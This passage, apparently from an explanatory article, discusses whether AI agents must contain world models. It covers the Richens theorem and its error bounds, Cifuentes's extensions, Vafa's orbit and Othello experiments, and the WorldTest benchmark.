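| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | red |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | blue |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | blue |

The outsider increases k until the robot switches to blue, which happens at k = 3. Richens and colleagues' algorithm then estimates the probability as (3 − ½)/10 = 0.25, fairly close to the true value of 0.30. The outsider only needs to know which button the robot would press, so nobody has to push the door. Repeating this for every state, action and possible next state gives a complete transition model.

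A less competent robot gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.2, it still has to switch at k = 3 to meet the required success rate. With δ = 0.5, it may switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so the estimate could be 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35.

Using more pushes makes the estimate more precise but requires a deeper goal. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the outcome, and pressing the button adds another. Ten pushes therefore give a depth of 21. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the theorem guarantees that

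|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the sticky door, this gives the following limits on the error:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 2,001 has the same guarantee of model accuracy as a perfect agent on goals of depth 201. Even a poor agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

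Rare events are an exception. If an action causes an accident one time in a thousand, the error limit for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the accident's probability. The agent may therefore treat the accident as impossible.

The general limit is also loose when δ is small, because the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. But extracting a model accurate enough for planning may still require very deep goals. In the earlier worst-case analysis, an error of 0.001 gave a useful guarantee at a discount of 0.99. A perfect agent would need goals of depth about 2,000 to reveal the door's probability that precisely, and an agent with δ = 0.5 would need a depth of roughly 78,000.

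*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the agent needs to handle only simpler alternatives. For example, the robot could choose between the door opening on one push and the door staying shut on several pushes in a row. If each push has a 30% chance of opening the door, the robot should prefer one opening to four failures (24%), but prefer three failures (34%) to one opening. We can infer from these two choices alone that the probability of opening is between about 0.276 and 0.318. With such goals, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

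### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only goals they must reach on their next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. If pushing opens a door 30% of the time and pulling opens it 10% of the time, the agent pushes. It would also push if the probabilities were 90% and 80%.

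Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent put no limit on any transition probability. All actions might have the same effects, and then every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were. Goals with repeated attempts are more informative because the agent has to compare different combinations of the same probability. In the last example, preferring one opening to four failures means that p is greater than (1 − p)⁴, which puts a lower bound on p.

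### Extractable and usable models

Suppose the robot stores the better button for each k in a table: red, red, red, blue, and so on. The table gives perfect choices for these goals, and an outsider can use it to estimate that the door opens about 25% of the time. Someone then gives the robot a reward for getting through the door within five pushes and asks it to compare this with another route. The chance of success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, but the robot has no way to calculate this from its table. The outsider could make the comparison by extracting the probabilities and giving them to a planner.

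A model is extractable if an outside procedure can calculate it from the agent's behaviour. It is usable if the agent itself can apply it to a new goal. Richens and colleagues prove that general agents contain an extractable model, but acknowledge that this doesn't show an agent uses the model to plan.

Others sometimes interpret the theorem more broadly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate environments for other agents, cites it as proof that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. The conference version of the theorem paper also had a stronger title, *General agents need world models*. "Need" is fair if it refers to information about the environment, but the theorem doesn't show that an agent needs a separate part that predicts the next state.

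The proof doesn't show that an agent must have something better than a table, because for each transition it uses only a short list of goals, which would easily fit in one. There is still a reasonable argument, based on efficient learning, that realistic agents would have something better. As Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store a separate answer for each. An agent that handles most of them has to calculate its answers from something more compact, and knowledge of the transitions is an obvious candidate. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain why agents trained on many tasks sometimes succeed at others.

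Their experiment doesn't settle the question either. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, then extracted a model from each agent's choices using a simplified version of the algorithm. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the extracted models' average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on only 500 steps, it never fell below about 0.155, probably because the agents' own knowledge was wrong.

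Extraction worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, so competence at every goal may not be necessary in practice. However, these agents had an explicit world model and used it to plan. The experiment confirms that the procedure can recover such a model from behaviour, but doesn't test whether an agent would develop a model if it didn't start with one.

### How far the assumptions can be relaxed

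Real agents often act partly at random, which the original theorem excludes. Suppose the robot flips a coin to choose its button. If blue succeeds with probability P, red succeeds with probability 1 − P, so the coin gives it

½P + ½(1 − P) = ½.

No policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so this robot achieves at least half of the best possible success rate without any information about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below one half for random agents, and proves that the result then still holds with a larger error.

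He also extends it to agents that can't fully observe their environment. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true state and the agent has unlimited time. In complete darkness, the robot would need knowledge only to choose which button to press. It could then move at random and would eventually push the door ten times, perhaps without knowing it had done so.

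Cifuentes points out that this extension may fail under more practical conditions. If the goals refer to what the agent observes and every state looks the same, the best policy no longer depends on the transition probabilities, so they can't be extracted. A penalty for delay might also make the theorem false, because moving at random would no longer be optimal. Most agents in the earlier experiments learned from discounted rewards, which penalize delay, and many received their goals as images.

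Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that can adapt to many changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. For example, suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together. An agent pursuing goals in this environment needs to know only that both will come on. If someone removes the bulb, the agent also needs to know whether the lamp triggers the buzzer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

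### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well can use what it has learned for a related task. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

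They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers supplied the correct force for 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. The transformer predicted the remaining forces poorly.

Next, they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

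Missing information may explain some of the transformer's errors, but not its poor predictions for our solar system. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the transformer hardly needed the mass to predict the orbit and could hardly infer it from the orbit. For the solar system, however, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each orbit so that the largest was 1, which cancels the masses. The transformer only had to predict the direction and relative strength of the force, which depend on the positions it received. The researchers also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals much more about those masses. The resulting formula was still wrong, with the force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

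The comparison model had an advantage, because it received the relevant quantities directly while the transformer had to find them in a long list of coordinates. So the experiment doesn't show that the transformer contained no information about gravity. Someone could extract that information by fitting an orbit to the transformer's predicted positions and calculating the planet's acceleration at each point, but fine-tuning didn't lead the transformer to use it.

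### Different boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran a more general version of this test on the board game Othello. They trained several types of network to predict the next move, then fine-tuned them on small artificial tasks. Each task randomly assigned 0 or 1 to every board state. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer whenever two sequences of moves lead to the same board. Across many tasks, it should not consistently give matching answers for different boards. Each of these two properties is scored separately, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

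| Network | Consistent on identical boards | Separates different boards |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba, no earlier training | 0.303 | 0.929 |
| Mamba, trained to predict moves | 0.682 | 0.728 |

Training on move prediction made the transformer no more consistent and worse at separating different boards. It made Mamba, a recurrent network, more consistent but also worse at separating boards. Even so, the moves that the trained networks predicted as most likely were legal about 90% of the time.

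Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had some pieces wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks merged states that their training task didn't require them to distinguish, much like the decision-focused model at the junction. Networks that did better on these measures also did better on new tasks that depend on the board, such as predicting which player has more pieces.

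These results don't contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem, because the networks took no actions and had no goals, so they didn't meet its conditions. The results are more relevant to relabelling, because a new reward predictor trained on a model's latent states may generalize wrongly even if the model predicts the future well. A planner with an explicit cost, such as the distance to a goal, avoids this problem because it doesn't have to learn a new quantity from examples.

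### WorldTest: exploration followed by a changed environment

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, in which the agent must collect its own data, whereas Vafa and colleagues chose the data for their networks. The agent explores an environment without rewards, decides when to stop, and can restart the environment to test hypotheses. It then receives a task in a modified version of the environment.

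The researchers' benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this method to 43 small grid worlds. Each has one task of each of three types, for a total of 129. In the first type, the agent sees a recording with some parts hidden and has to fill in the hidden parts of the final image. In the second, the environment's rules change at some point, and the agent has to report the first step at which its observations no longer fit the old rules. In the third, a planning task, the agent has to arrange the objects in a specified way.

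The score depends only on what the agent does in the task, so the test doesn't require any particular kind of world model. The test also covers knowledge that ordinary reward tests may miss, because an agent can earn a high reward by memorizing a good route without learning what is happening behind an obstacle or when the rules have changed.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five frontier AI models, and the people did substantially better. The researchers attribute this to differences in how people and models explore and revise their beliefs. If this is right, the models may have struggled more with learning how the environment works than with applying that knowledge to a new task. Researchers could separate the two by giving people and models the same recorded exploration and comparing how well they use it.

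There seem to be no published AutumnBench scores for models released since, and the gap may already be out of date.

WorldTest also makes reuse somewhat easier by announcing the type of task before exploration begins. An agent that expects a planning task can concentrate on learning what its actions do, and one that expects the rules to change can study what normally happens. A harder version would let the agent explore once and then set it all three types of task, without telling it the types beforehand. The task with changing rules ends when the agent reports the change, so it doesn't test whether the agent can then revise its plans for places it isn't visiting. DreamerV2 failed to do this in the LoCA experiments.
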